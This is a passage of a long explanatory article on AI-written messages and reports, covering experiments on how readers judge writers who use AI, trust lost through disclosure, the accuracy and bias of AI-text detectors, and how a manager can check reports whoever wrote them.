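A d of 1.69 is very large. If the ratings follow bell curves, the average reader who knew AI had written the email thought less of Alex than about 95% of the readers who believed Alex had written it.

Readers who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written the email. Most of the uninformed group probably hadn't thought of AI, because readers were harsher when the researchers raised the possibility. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had ever done so, and only 34% of the people close to them.

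Even when the researchers raised the possibility of AI, readers' opinions stayed fairly close to those of readers who believed Alex had written the email. If readers combine the impressions they would form if they were sure Alex or AI wrote it, weighting each by how likely they think it is, their rating of 0.13 implies that they put the chance of AI at about a fifth. Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that readers may instead have suspected AI more than this but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation seems worse than being naive.

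The researchers ran a second experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan's *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (2026) reports that it produced the same pattern. People who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more likely to suspect others of doing so.

These readers were judging imaginary senders and had nothing at stake, whereas a manager who knows how an employee usually writes might notice a change. Molnar also points out that suspicion is already routine in universities, where many teachers look for AI in students' work.

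### When the writer discloses it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell in every experiment, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output.

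In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann had 94 people imagine working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a drop of about 15% (d = 0.46). With so few participants, the true d could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.9, though a replication confirmed the pattern. Because the comparison was with saying nothing, the difference is also the amount of trust the director would keep by not disclosing.

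Participants who saw the disclosure rated the director's way of working as less typical, and rated him as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice something unusual, which then makes them question the person's effort and sincerity. Disclosure lowered all three ratings, but the experiment can't establish that they fell in this order.

The amount of AI use seems to matter too, although the evidence conflicts. Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon showed 1,100 people emails from managers, with the parts that AI had written or edited highlighted. According to USC Marshall, the University of Southern California's business school, readers hardly penalised managers for a little editing but found mostly AI-written emails inauthentic. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested messages on 547 people and found a penalty for both AI-assisted and entirely AI-written text.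 The results may differ because Coman and Cardon's readers could see how little the AI had done, whereas a reader who is merely told that AI was used only for proofreading has to take the writer's word for it.

Disclosing AI use in more detail can reduce trust. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read news articles with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice reduced trust. It also made people less willing to subscribe, although about two thirds of the participants said they preferred detailed notices.

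The detailed notices may have lowered trust because they suggested that AI had done more of the work, even though the articles were the same. For articles with only minor AI edits, the one-line notice mentioned an extra layer of editing just before publication, while the detailed notice listed help with structure, language and fact-checking.

### Why hidden editing cost nothing on LinkedIn

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, an experiment from November 2026, seems at first to contradict these findings. It used six real posts from before 2020 and revisions of them by two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3. Each of the 214 participants, including 20 from a pilot study, rated one original post and three revised ones.

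The AI-edited posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125), and the result for transparency was similar. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that AI editing would raise both ratings, but the results are consistent with no effect and make a large average change in either direction unlikely.

None of the posts carried a label, so the LinkedIn experiment tested hidden AI editing. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the University of Arizona experiments, which tested what happens when people learn about AI use. It also fits what Zhu and Molnar found when they told readers nothing.

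The LinkedIn researchers attribute their result to readers barely being able to tell the posts apart. When participants later judged whether AI had altered each post, 49% of their answers were right. This figure understates their ability, because three quarters of the posts were AI-edited and "don't know" counted as wrong. Participants called 43% of the edited posts AI, compared with 22% of the originals. Without the undecided answers, and with equal numbers of edited and original posts, their accuracy would be about 63%, slightly above the 59% in TURING.

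Many participants could evidently notice a difference when asked to look for one. But they had rated the posts' trustworthiness before anyone mentioned AI, which may be the main reason the editing didn't reduce trust.

Two opposite effects may also have partly cancelled each other out. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the edited posts lower than the originals, while those who said they had not done this rated the edited posts slightly higher. This link was weak (a correlation of −0.18 for trustworthiness), and the question about how they had judged the posts came after the detection task, which may have affected what they remembered.

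One of the four prompts told the models to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy and transparent than posts the models had only refined. They had no way of knowing that the author had neither supplied nor checked the new idea. In the delivery firm's report, the chatbot's remark about driver shortages could likewise make the employee seem better informed.

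### When readers suspect it

Readers sometimes suspect AI without being prompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers. A language model flagged 38 of them for alleging that AI had written the book, and closer reading confirmed that 36 made this allegation. The model flagged 35% of these reviews for books about generative AI, but less than 6% in every other category, including gardening and American history.

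Eight of the 36 reviewers mainly cited the writing style, seven cited shallow content, and another seven gave no evidence. The most concrete evidence came from four who pointed to visible AI output, such as odd pictures in a colouring book, and three who doubted that the author existed.

At least two of the accusations were wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. One reviewer said the 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT". Some readers now seem to call a book "AI-generated" when they mean it is generic or repetitive.

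The accused books didn't sell noticeably worse. Their median position on Amazon's bestseller lists was 5.5, compared with 7 for the others. But this can't show that suspicion is harmless to authors, because the study included only bestsellers, and a book whose sales collapsed after an accusation would have dropped out of the sample.

Zhu and Molnar's first experiment gives a better idea of how much wrong suspicion harms a human writer. The groups read the same emails, so their ratings differed because of what they believed about Alex. Readers with the same doubts would presumably have been just as harsh if Alex really had written the email. Considering AI use possible lowered readers' impression of Alex by 0.26 points on the scale in the table, about a fifth of the 1.33-point drop among readers who were certain of it.

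The LinkedIn paper describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and told them that some hosts had used an AI writing assistant. Readers trusted those hosts less.

Ratings also don't measure the practical consequences. Molnar told Dolan that a growing number of students are suing colleges that failed or expelled them over suspected AI use. The finished text alone can't prove that an innocent writer wrote it.

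### The incentive to conceal

The employee at the delivery firm has a selfish reason not to mention the chatbot, because her manager will probably trust her less if she does. Otherwise, he probably won't think of AI, and he may even trust her more than if she had written the report alone, as readers did with AI-assisted authors in the study by Röttger and colleagues.

Concealment is riskier if someone may find out. Ober reports that trust falls further when another person reveals the AI use than when the writer discloses it. Suppose the employee loses an amount of trust D by disclosing and a larger amount E if someone exposes her, and the chance of exposure is q. Her expected loss from concealment is q × E, so keeping quiet pays when

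q < D/E.

If exposure reduces trust in a writer twice as much as disclosing her AI use would, she keeps more trust on average by concealing it unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. If exposure reduces trust five times as much, the threshold is 20%. Any extra trust she gains while nobody knows she used AI makes concealment more attractive.

Even if each report has only a 2% chance of exposing her, the chance that she is caught at least once in 50 weekly reports is about 64%. One discovery could make the manager doubt all her earlier reports. He might find out without recognising the style, for instance by asking about a figure she can't explain.

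In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront about AI use may be better than hiding it. This is sensible advice for people who use AI regularly and could easily be found out. Someone who uses it for an occasional email is still better off not mentioning it, unless they care about honesty for its own sake.

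Employers could require disclosure, but if nobody enforces the rule, employees who follow it lose their colleagues' trust while those who ignore it do not. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend strong enforcement of any such rule. Enforcement requires a way to catch people who hide their AI use without accusing people who didn't use it.

The penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as AI use becomes more common. When Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about a human resources manager who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, 54 of the people asked had no concerns. In the Airbnb research, readers penalised profiles they suspected were AI-written if they believed only some were, but not if they believed all were. Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* that people who used AI at least every other day judged AI-written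 messages slightly less harshly than others did.

The penalty shows little sign of fading so far. In the sixteen experiments on creative writing, disclosure lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, and *The authenticity penalty* reports that the effect stayed the same throughout the study period.

Familiarity may not remove every reason for the penalty either. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, readers thought less of people who used AI because these people seemed to have put in less mental effort and their messages seemed to reflect their feelings less accurately. Even if everyone sent AI-written apologies, a friend could still object to one for both reasons. People don't expect a report on late orders to express feelings, so the penalty may fade sooner for such reports.

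If AI use becomes normal but people still don't disclose it, those who write for themselves will suffer more from readers' suspicion. Readers who knew that the text could have come from a person or AI rated Alex as though the chance of AI use was about one in five. If they had thought it was one in two, the same calculation would put their impression at about −0.3, halfway to the rating for a known AI user, even if Alex had written every word. Alex could tell them that no AI was used, but people who had used AI could claim the same. Molnar notes that some employers already give less weight to cover letters and rely more on recommendations and meeting people in person.

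A customer who cares only about getting accurate information about late orders has little reason to think less of the employee for using a chatbot. *LLM or Human?* cites research by Rae in which disclosing AI use didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but made its author seem less qualified and less hard-working. In an experiment cited by the LinkedIn paper, Li and Yang also found that an AI label didn't significantly affect how accurate or credible readers considered a text.

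Disclosure may therefore do little harm to the customer's trust in the employee, because the customer needs only the report, but more harm to the manager's trust, because the manager also evaluates her work. If so, she has the strongest reason to hide the chatbot from her manager, who is supposed to check what she wrote.

Even readers who care only about the result can use the information. In Prajod and colleagues' news experiment, participants could look up an article's source by spending a token from a supply they believed was limited. They did this more often when they saw either kind of notice.

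Lower trust can be reasonable if nobody has checked what the AI wrote. But readers can penalise only the AI use they know about, so an employee who verifies every figure and discloses using a chatbot may be trusted less than a colleague who pastes in a chatbot's answer unread and doesn't mention it.

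## Can software recognise AI text where readers cannot?

An employer who requires people to disclose AI use needs a way to find out who doesn't, and most managers can't tell by reading. The two AI detectors that judged the TURING texts made far fewer mistakes than people did, and the best commercial products are now even more accurate. But these results are averages over many texts, and a manager has to decide about one employee's report.

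### From labelled examples to a score

To build a detector, developers collect many texts that they know to be human-written or AI-generated, ideally on similar subjects. A program with adjustable weights, often a small language model, calculates a score from 0 to 1 for each text. When a human text gets a high score or an AI text a low one, an algorithm changes the weights to make the error smaller. After enough examples, the program also gives high scores to new texts that resemble the AI examples. The user chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human texts wrongly flagged but increases the number of AI texts missed.

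Some detectors instead measure how predictable the wording is. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) uses entropy, the average of −log P over all the tokens in a text, where P is the probability a language model gave each token based on those before it. (Perplexity, the better-known measure, rises and falls with entropy.) In the paper's main Czech collection, AI text averaged 2.14 and human text 3.30. However, conventional prose is predictable whoever writes it. Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, so a threshold halfway between the AI and human averages would flag most of them as AI.

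Suppose a detector gives the employee's report a score of 0.95. The manager can read this as a 95% chance that she used AI only if 95% of the reports he receives with that score are AI-generated. That share depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is the proportion of all the reports he receives that are AI-generated.

A detector's score can also mislead people who read it as a probability. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the threshold that best separated human from AI text for the commercial detector Pangram was about 0.24 for news and 0.002 for restaurant reviews. A restaurant review that scored 0.01 would count as AI-generated, even though the score looks like a 1% chance.

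*Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) tested the detection of AI-written text in Kazakh. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector flagged 9.5% of human passages as AI-written. The researchers set a stricter threshold using human texts the detector had not seen, which reduced this to 1.3%. But the detection rate for text by KazLLM, a Kazakh language model, fell from 78% to 33%.

Some products report a percentage that measures a share of the text rather than a probability. Pangram divides a long text into passages and labels each one, so "40% AI" can mean that it labelled 40% of the text as AI. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that this share is only the detector's output, which nobody has independently established. Pangram also warns in its documentation that AI translations are outside the detector's scope. No score shows who added the AI wording, which could have been a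 colleague who edited an employee's draft.

### Error rates and policy caps

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older open detector trained on GPT-2 text. They used 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, including news, reviews, CVs and novels. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each generated a matching set.

A detector that flags every text has a perfect detection rate, so the researchers also compared the detectors under a "policy cap". The employer or university first decides what false positive rate it can tolerate. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that limit on human texts and compares the detection rates. This avoids comparing scores on different scales.

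The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Detector | False positive rate, threshold 0.5 | Detection rate, threshold 0.5 | Detection rate, 0.5% cap | Detection rate, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 97–99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% | 0% | 97–99.8% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 63–97% | 77–99% | 86–99.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 98–99.5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

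Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram meets a strict cap on false positives without losing accuracy. That is a fair reading, but the table makes GPTZero look worse than it is. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 14 human passages, and a 0.5% cap allows only nine. Nearly all its scores were so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold made no difference, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. On another sample of human passages, GPTZero could plausibly have made nine errors and passed easily.

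The sample is also too small to measure Pangram's false positive rate precisely. Pangram made no errors on 1,992 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. The study's strictest cap on that rate, 0.01%, is too low to check with this sample, because a single error would be 0.05%.

Capping the false positive rate can reveal weaknesses that a general measure of accuracy hides. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 5,000 texts. The paper's own detector, TELL, had an AUC of 0.927, and another, MAGE, had 0.913. But at a false positive rate of 1%, TELL caught 63.8% of the AI texts and MAGE only 4.2%. MAGE must have given some human texts very high scores, which hardly affects the AUC but could lead a school to wrongly accuse students.

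Jabarian and Imas also tested detectors on passages under 50 words, about the length of a brief email. Depending on the genre, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human passages as AI, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Pangram caught almost all the AI reviews and blog passages but missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, probably two out of nine, since the news rates are all multiples of one ninth. GPTZero missed 44% of the same set. OriginalityAI gave no score for some of the short passages, which is arguably the most sensible response.

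Rewriting AI text can lower the detection rate, much more for some detectors than for others.

### When AI text imitates a style

The research organisation Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors in 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT's release, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction authors and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 297 passages from plain prompts and 297 imitating particular authors.

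| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

The detectors missed only 1% to 5% of the imitations of fiction. Epoch AI doesn't explain why imitations of scientific text were so much harder to detect. One plausible reason is that scientists write in a conventional, impersonal style, so an AI has less to get wrong when imitating them. If so, a report on late orders may be closer in difficulty to the scientific passages than to the stories. People may have AI imitate a style without meaning to deceive anyone, since many firms want their reports to follow a house style.

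Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, because an AI had written every word of these passages. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. The results for individual models are less certain. Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's scientific imitations, for example, but there were only 33 of them.

Sixteen of OriginalityAI's 19 false positives were passages of fiction, a tenth of all the human fiction in the test. In the earlier study, by Jabarian and Imas, half of the human passages came from novels, yet OriginalityAI flagged almost none of them at a threshold of 0.5. Those novels predate 2000, and many are much older, so they may be unusually easy to tell from AI text. The two studies also used different settings, but a false positive rate measured on old novels can't be assumed to hold for living authors.

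### Language models as detectors

Until recently, chatbots were poor at telling whether AI had written a text. In the paired test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 usually mistook its own answers for human ones. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that this has changed.

Each model read one document at a time, without web access, other tools or samples for comparison. It had to list the features it found, quote examples and weigh the evidence. It then estimated AI's share of the prose and, separately, of the ideas. "Ideas" meant what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order.

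The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini flagged one as AI-generated and Pangram flagged none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were about as accurate overall.

Language models have quickly become better at recognising AI-written prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. GPT-5.2 (2025) reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) reached 94%. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%.

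The sample included documents whose ideas and prose had different sources. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among six leading closed models.

| Source of the ideas | Source of the prose | Right about the prose | Right about the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 99.6–100% | 99.6–100% |
| AI | Person | 96–100% | 30–98% |
| AI | AI | 95.8–98.6% | 88.5–93.7% |
| Person | AI | 76.9–81.2% | 95.9–99.3% |

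On prose, the models did worst when AI had reworded a person's ideas. Some of these errors depend on how AI prose is defined, because Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, and many people would still call the result human. The researchers didn't score Pangram on these documents because it uses a different definition.

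The most relevant documents for judging the employee's recommendation to move a driver are those that express AI ideas in a person's own words. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI's in 98% of such documents, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 50 of these documents, and all were stories that people had written from a model's plot. Models often spell out a story's moral, and rewording doesn't remove it. A sensible suggestion about drivers has no similar sign of AI, so Fable 5.2 probably wouldn't reach 98% on office reports.

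Since most of the collections are public, the models might have seen the documents in training. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories written after the models were trained, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. They also tested 1,000 recent news articles. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as AI-written 0.5% of those that Pangram labelled human. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so either program could have been wrong where they disagreed.

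One of the researchers works for Pangram, which also gave the project free credits, so its scores call for some caution. However, Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, also ranked Pangram first. If anything, the price comparison is unfavourable to Pangram, which cost $376 per 1,000 documents, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $27.

Language models can also give reasons rather than just a score, but the reasons can be wrong. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022. On texts that presented human ideas in AI prose, it judged the prose correctly 35% of the time when it used this argument and 80% of the time when it did not.

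These results don't show that a model can confirm who wrote a particular report. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews, but its success depended on how much of the person's writing it had probably seen. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown to it, a group that would include most employees.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

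If 10,000 students each hand in one essay that they wrote themselves, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% will flag about 50 of them. If each student instead hands in five such essays and the errors are independent, the detector will flag at least one essay from about 2.5% of the students (1 − 0.995⁵), or nearly 250 people.

Errors probably aren't independent, though. If a student's natural style resembles AI text, a detector may flag that student repeatedly, while others run almost no risk. The error rate for some people can therefore be much higher than the 0.5% average.

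**Non-native writers.** The best-known evidence of this kind is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans', as Al Ali and colleagues report. The Chinese students' essays had lower perplexity, probably because they used a smaller vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that when Liang's team simplified the word choices in the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

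Later evidence is much more favourable than these figures, which people still cite as though they described current products. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that its detector treated non-native writers significantly differently only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. A company's tests of its own product are weak evidence, but independent studies have also been more favourable.

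*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 real applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could use ChatGPT. The false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. This is better evidence than the 2023 study because the essays come from the setting where a wrong flag would do harm. However, it applies to one product at a strict threshold, since the paper counted only high-confidence verdicts of "AI written".

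Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three kinds of detector. Czech learners' essays were less predictable than native speakers', because grammatical errors make words less probable, and the detectors also worked without relying on perplexity. The detectors had far more trouble with unfamiliar genres than with non-native writers. The simplest detector, which had learned mainly from newspapers and magazines, flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the native speakers' as AI-written, a difference that could be due to chance, but it flagged 80% of the thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT.

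Free detectors can still be very inaccurate. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so these rates don't show whether the detectors are biased against non-native speakers. The study also compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected. After editing, the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Both versions were human work, so the detectors were reacting to style.

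Some autistic people report that others often take their writing for AI. For *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran an AI-text detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, it flagged 1.7% and 1.2%. Both differences were statistically significant.

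They are also small, and they may not apply to any detector an employer would buy today. Chambers and Kelley used only OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2, and inferred who was autistic from where people posted. Versions of the same detector flagged over 90% of human texts in the studies by Jabarian and Imas and by Park and colleagues. Differences between the texts can hardly explain why the results vary so much, so the teams may have set up the detector or read its output differently. Someone still needs to test current products on writing by people whose diagnosis is known to settle the question about autistic writers.

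### A question or a penalty?

The case for acting on a detector's result is stronger than it was in 2023. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 webpages from a control period. At that rate, it would flag about one honest student in 10,000. Few other kinds of evidence about cheating are so rarely wrong, and a university could reasonably ask why it should ignore a detector's flags.

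Schnell points out that AI wording alone doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged about 80% of human research abstracts after a light AI edit, and GPTZero nearly 50%. No threshold kept these flags rare while still catching most fully rewritten abstracts. A correct flag may therefore reflect only permitted polishing. In *Issues with GenAI Detection*, Memorial University's CITL accordingly leaves the instructor to decide whether a violation took place.

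The low error rates were also measured on particular collections of text, and the accused person's writing may be unlike any of them. Running several detectors helps less than it seems. All seven detectors in the 2023 study flagged the same 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on at most about 3%. Detectors that learned similar patterns tend to make the same mistakes, so a second flag adds less evidence than an independent test would.

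Someone accused of using AI also needs to be given reasons they can respond to. Creo and Ranganath describe a professor who accuses a student because of a "95% AI" verdict and then can't explain it at a hearing. Their detector marks suspicious passages and gives reasons, which the student can at least dispute. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, found that some detectors recognised all the human writing in its test and others recognised none of it. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, the Guild wants publishers to disclose their methods and always let authors defend themselves.

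A flag from a well-tested detector is therefore enough to justify questioning the author, but not penalising her. The manager could ask the employee which parts the chatbot wrote and how she knows that the northern depot caused the delays. If the flag is wrong, answering takes a few minutes of her time, provided he asks without accusing her. To penalise her, he would need further evidence that she broke an existing rule of the firm.

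## What can oversight rest on if readers cannot tell?

A manager who has time to check only some reports might start with the ones that seem AI-written. Suppose he receives 100 reports, 30 of them AI-generated, and judges them like the invented reader with a 55% detection rate and a 37% false positive rate. On average, he will suspect 16.5 of the AI reports and 25.9 of the others, or about 42 in total. If he picked the same number at random, he would reach 12.7 of the AI reports on average, about four fewer than by following his suspicions.

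His aim is to find errors, though, and suspecting that a report is AI-written helps even less with that. If 20% of the AI reports and 10% of the human ones contain a serious error, 13 reports are faulty. This example also assumes that a full check always finds the error.

| How he picks about 42 reports | AI reports reached | Faulty reports reached |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| By suspicion | 16.5 | 5.9 |
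| With perfect recognition | 30 | 7.2 |

Even if he could recognise AI text perfectly, he would leave nearly six of the 13 faulty reports unchecked, because people wrote seven of them. This result depends on the assumed error rates. If half of the AI reports and only 5% of the human ones were faulty, he would check 15.6 of the 18.5 faulty reports with perfect recognition, 9.5 by choosing those he suspected were AI-written, and 7.8 by choosing at random. A good detector comes close to perfect recognition of undisguised text, so it could be worth using in a firm where AI reports are faulty much more often than human ones. The firm would have to check reports of both kinds to find out whether they are.

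### Does knowing the source make people check better?

The example assumes that the manager checks equally well whatever he believes about the author. To test this directly, researchers could give people the same flawed text, tell some that a person wrote it and others that AI did, and compare how many errors each group found. Researchers have run similar tests with code and translations, but apparently not with ordinary prose such as reports.

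In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 programmers, mostly students, to repair faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The researchers told half the programmers that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin. Of the 14 uninformed programmers, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised the code was AI-generated. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. The informed group also spent longer looking at the code and reported more effort.

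This is the best evidence that knowing the source helps, but with 14 people in each group the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, which nobody can do with a report.

An experiment with professional translators found the opposite effect. Daems and Macken misled some of them about whether a translation came from a person or a machine. The translators changed and improved machine translations most when they thought they were correcting a person's work. Li and Daems (2025) describe the experiment in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality*.

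Li and Daems had 16 students guess the source of translations and then correct them. Of the eight students given a machine-translated news text, the one who mistook it for human work corrected it better than those who recognised it. The study is too small to draw conclusions from.

Spending more time on a check doesn't necessarily make it better. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label made people look at the code for longer, by up to 60% for a complex section. But their eyes jumped just as far from one point to the next, which suggests that they weren't reading in more detail, although many said they were. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many of these faults the participants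 found.

In the closest experiment on prose, *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Everyone rated how logical the comments were from 1 to 5, but the researchers told different groups different things about the author. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as human and 2.53 when labelled as AI. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label.

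The group that saw no label rated the fallacies 2.40, so the AI label didn't make people more critical than no label. The human label made them less critical, and so did "human with AI assistance" (3.37). People in these two groups also finished about three minutes sooner. Participants had all just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and a low rating doesn't show that they found the error. Still, an employee's signature on a report is much like a human label, so the manager may read it less critically than he would an unsigned report.

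An AI label can even mislead readers. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people in China rate social media posts about health written by GPT-4. Labelling the posts as AI-generated made correct ones seem less credible and false ones more credible. The researchers suggest that people associate AI with objectivity, which may make a false claim more believable if it sounds factual. Only four of the posts were false, so the effect may not hold for misinformation in general.

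Telling people that AI wrote a piece of code may therefore help them find errors in it. With prose, there is more reason to avoid falsely implying that a human wrote it than to expect an AI label to help much.

### Checking the claims, whoever wrote them

The manager can check a report against the firm's records without knowing who wrote it. *Counting the Bandages* analyses when this is worth the time. If a report contains n claims, each takes time c to look up, an error that gets through costs L, and a share p of reports is faulty, then a full check pays when

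p × L > n × c.

In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts by another AI. The reviewer was told to assume that a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were faulty.

With these figures, the manager should check all 100 reports, because both error rates assumed above, 10% and 20%, exceed the 4.5% threshold. This would take him 45 hours and save an expected 130 hours. Knowing who wrote a report would change his decision only if the error rate were above the threshold for one kind of report and below it for the other.

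If the manager doesn't have 45 hours, he could check a few claims in every report. The AI reviewer caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Three lookups in each of the 100 reports would take 15 hours and, at the 48% rate, catch 6.2 of the 13 faulty ones. A full check of the 42 suspected reports would take 19 hours and catch 5.9. The difference is too small to rely on, since the 48% comes from only 25 drafts and the manager may choose his lookups differently. But spot checks seem to do about as well as following suspicions, and they don't single out employees whose style resembles a chatbot's.

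AI can do some of this checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93, so it helps to use more than one. AI reviewers may also be less swayed by a label saying who wrote a text. When Nahar and colleagues showed their comments to three language models, the models' ratings of the fallacies barely changed with the supposed author.

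Litvak did not count false alarms, so a person might spend a lot of time on wrong objections. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Looking up each claim can also miss omissions, because every sentence in the report on late orders can be true even if the report leaves out a second cause of the delays.

Readers also have nothing to check some statements against. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Pakistan about what they would hand over to AI. The teachers tended to delegate a task when a standard outside the model, such as a textbook or marking scheme, defined a correct result and they could apply that standard themselves. Nine accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or substantial help with them, but none let AI draft the learning objectives.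 Checking took time and subject knowledge, and private schools gave teachers more support for it than government schools did.

The manager can check the number of late orders in the delivery firm's report against the records. He can't look up whether moving a driver north is a good idea, so he has to judge that himself or discuss it with someone who knows the depots.

### What the author can say and show

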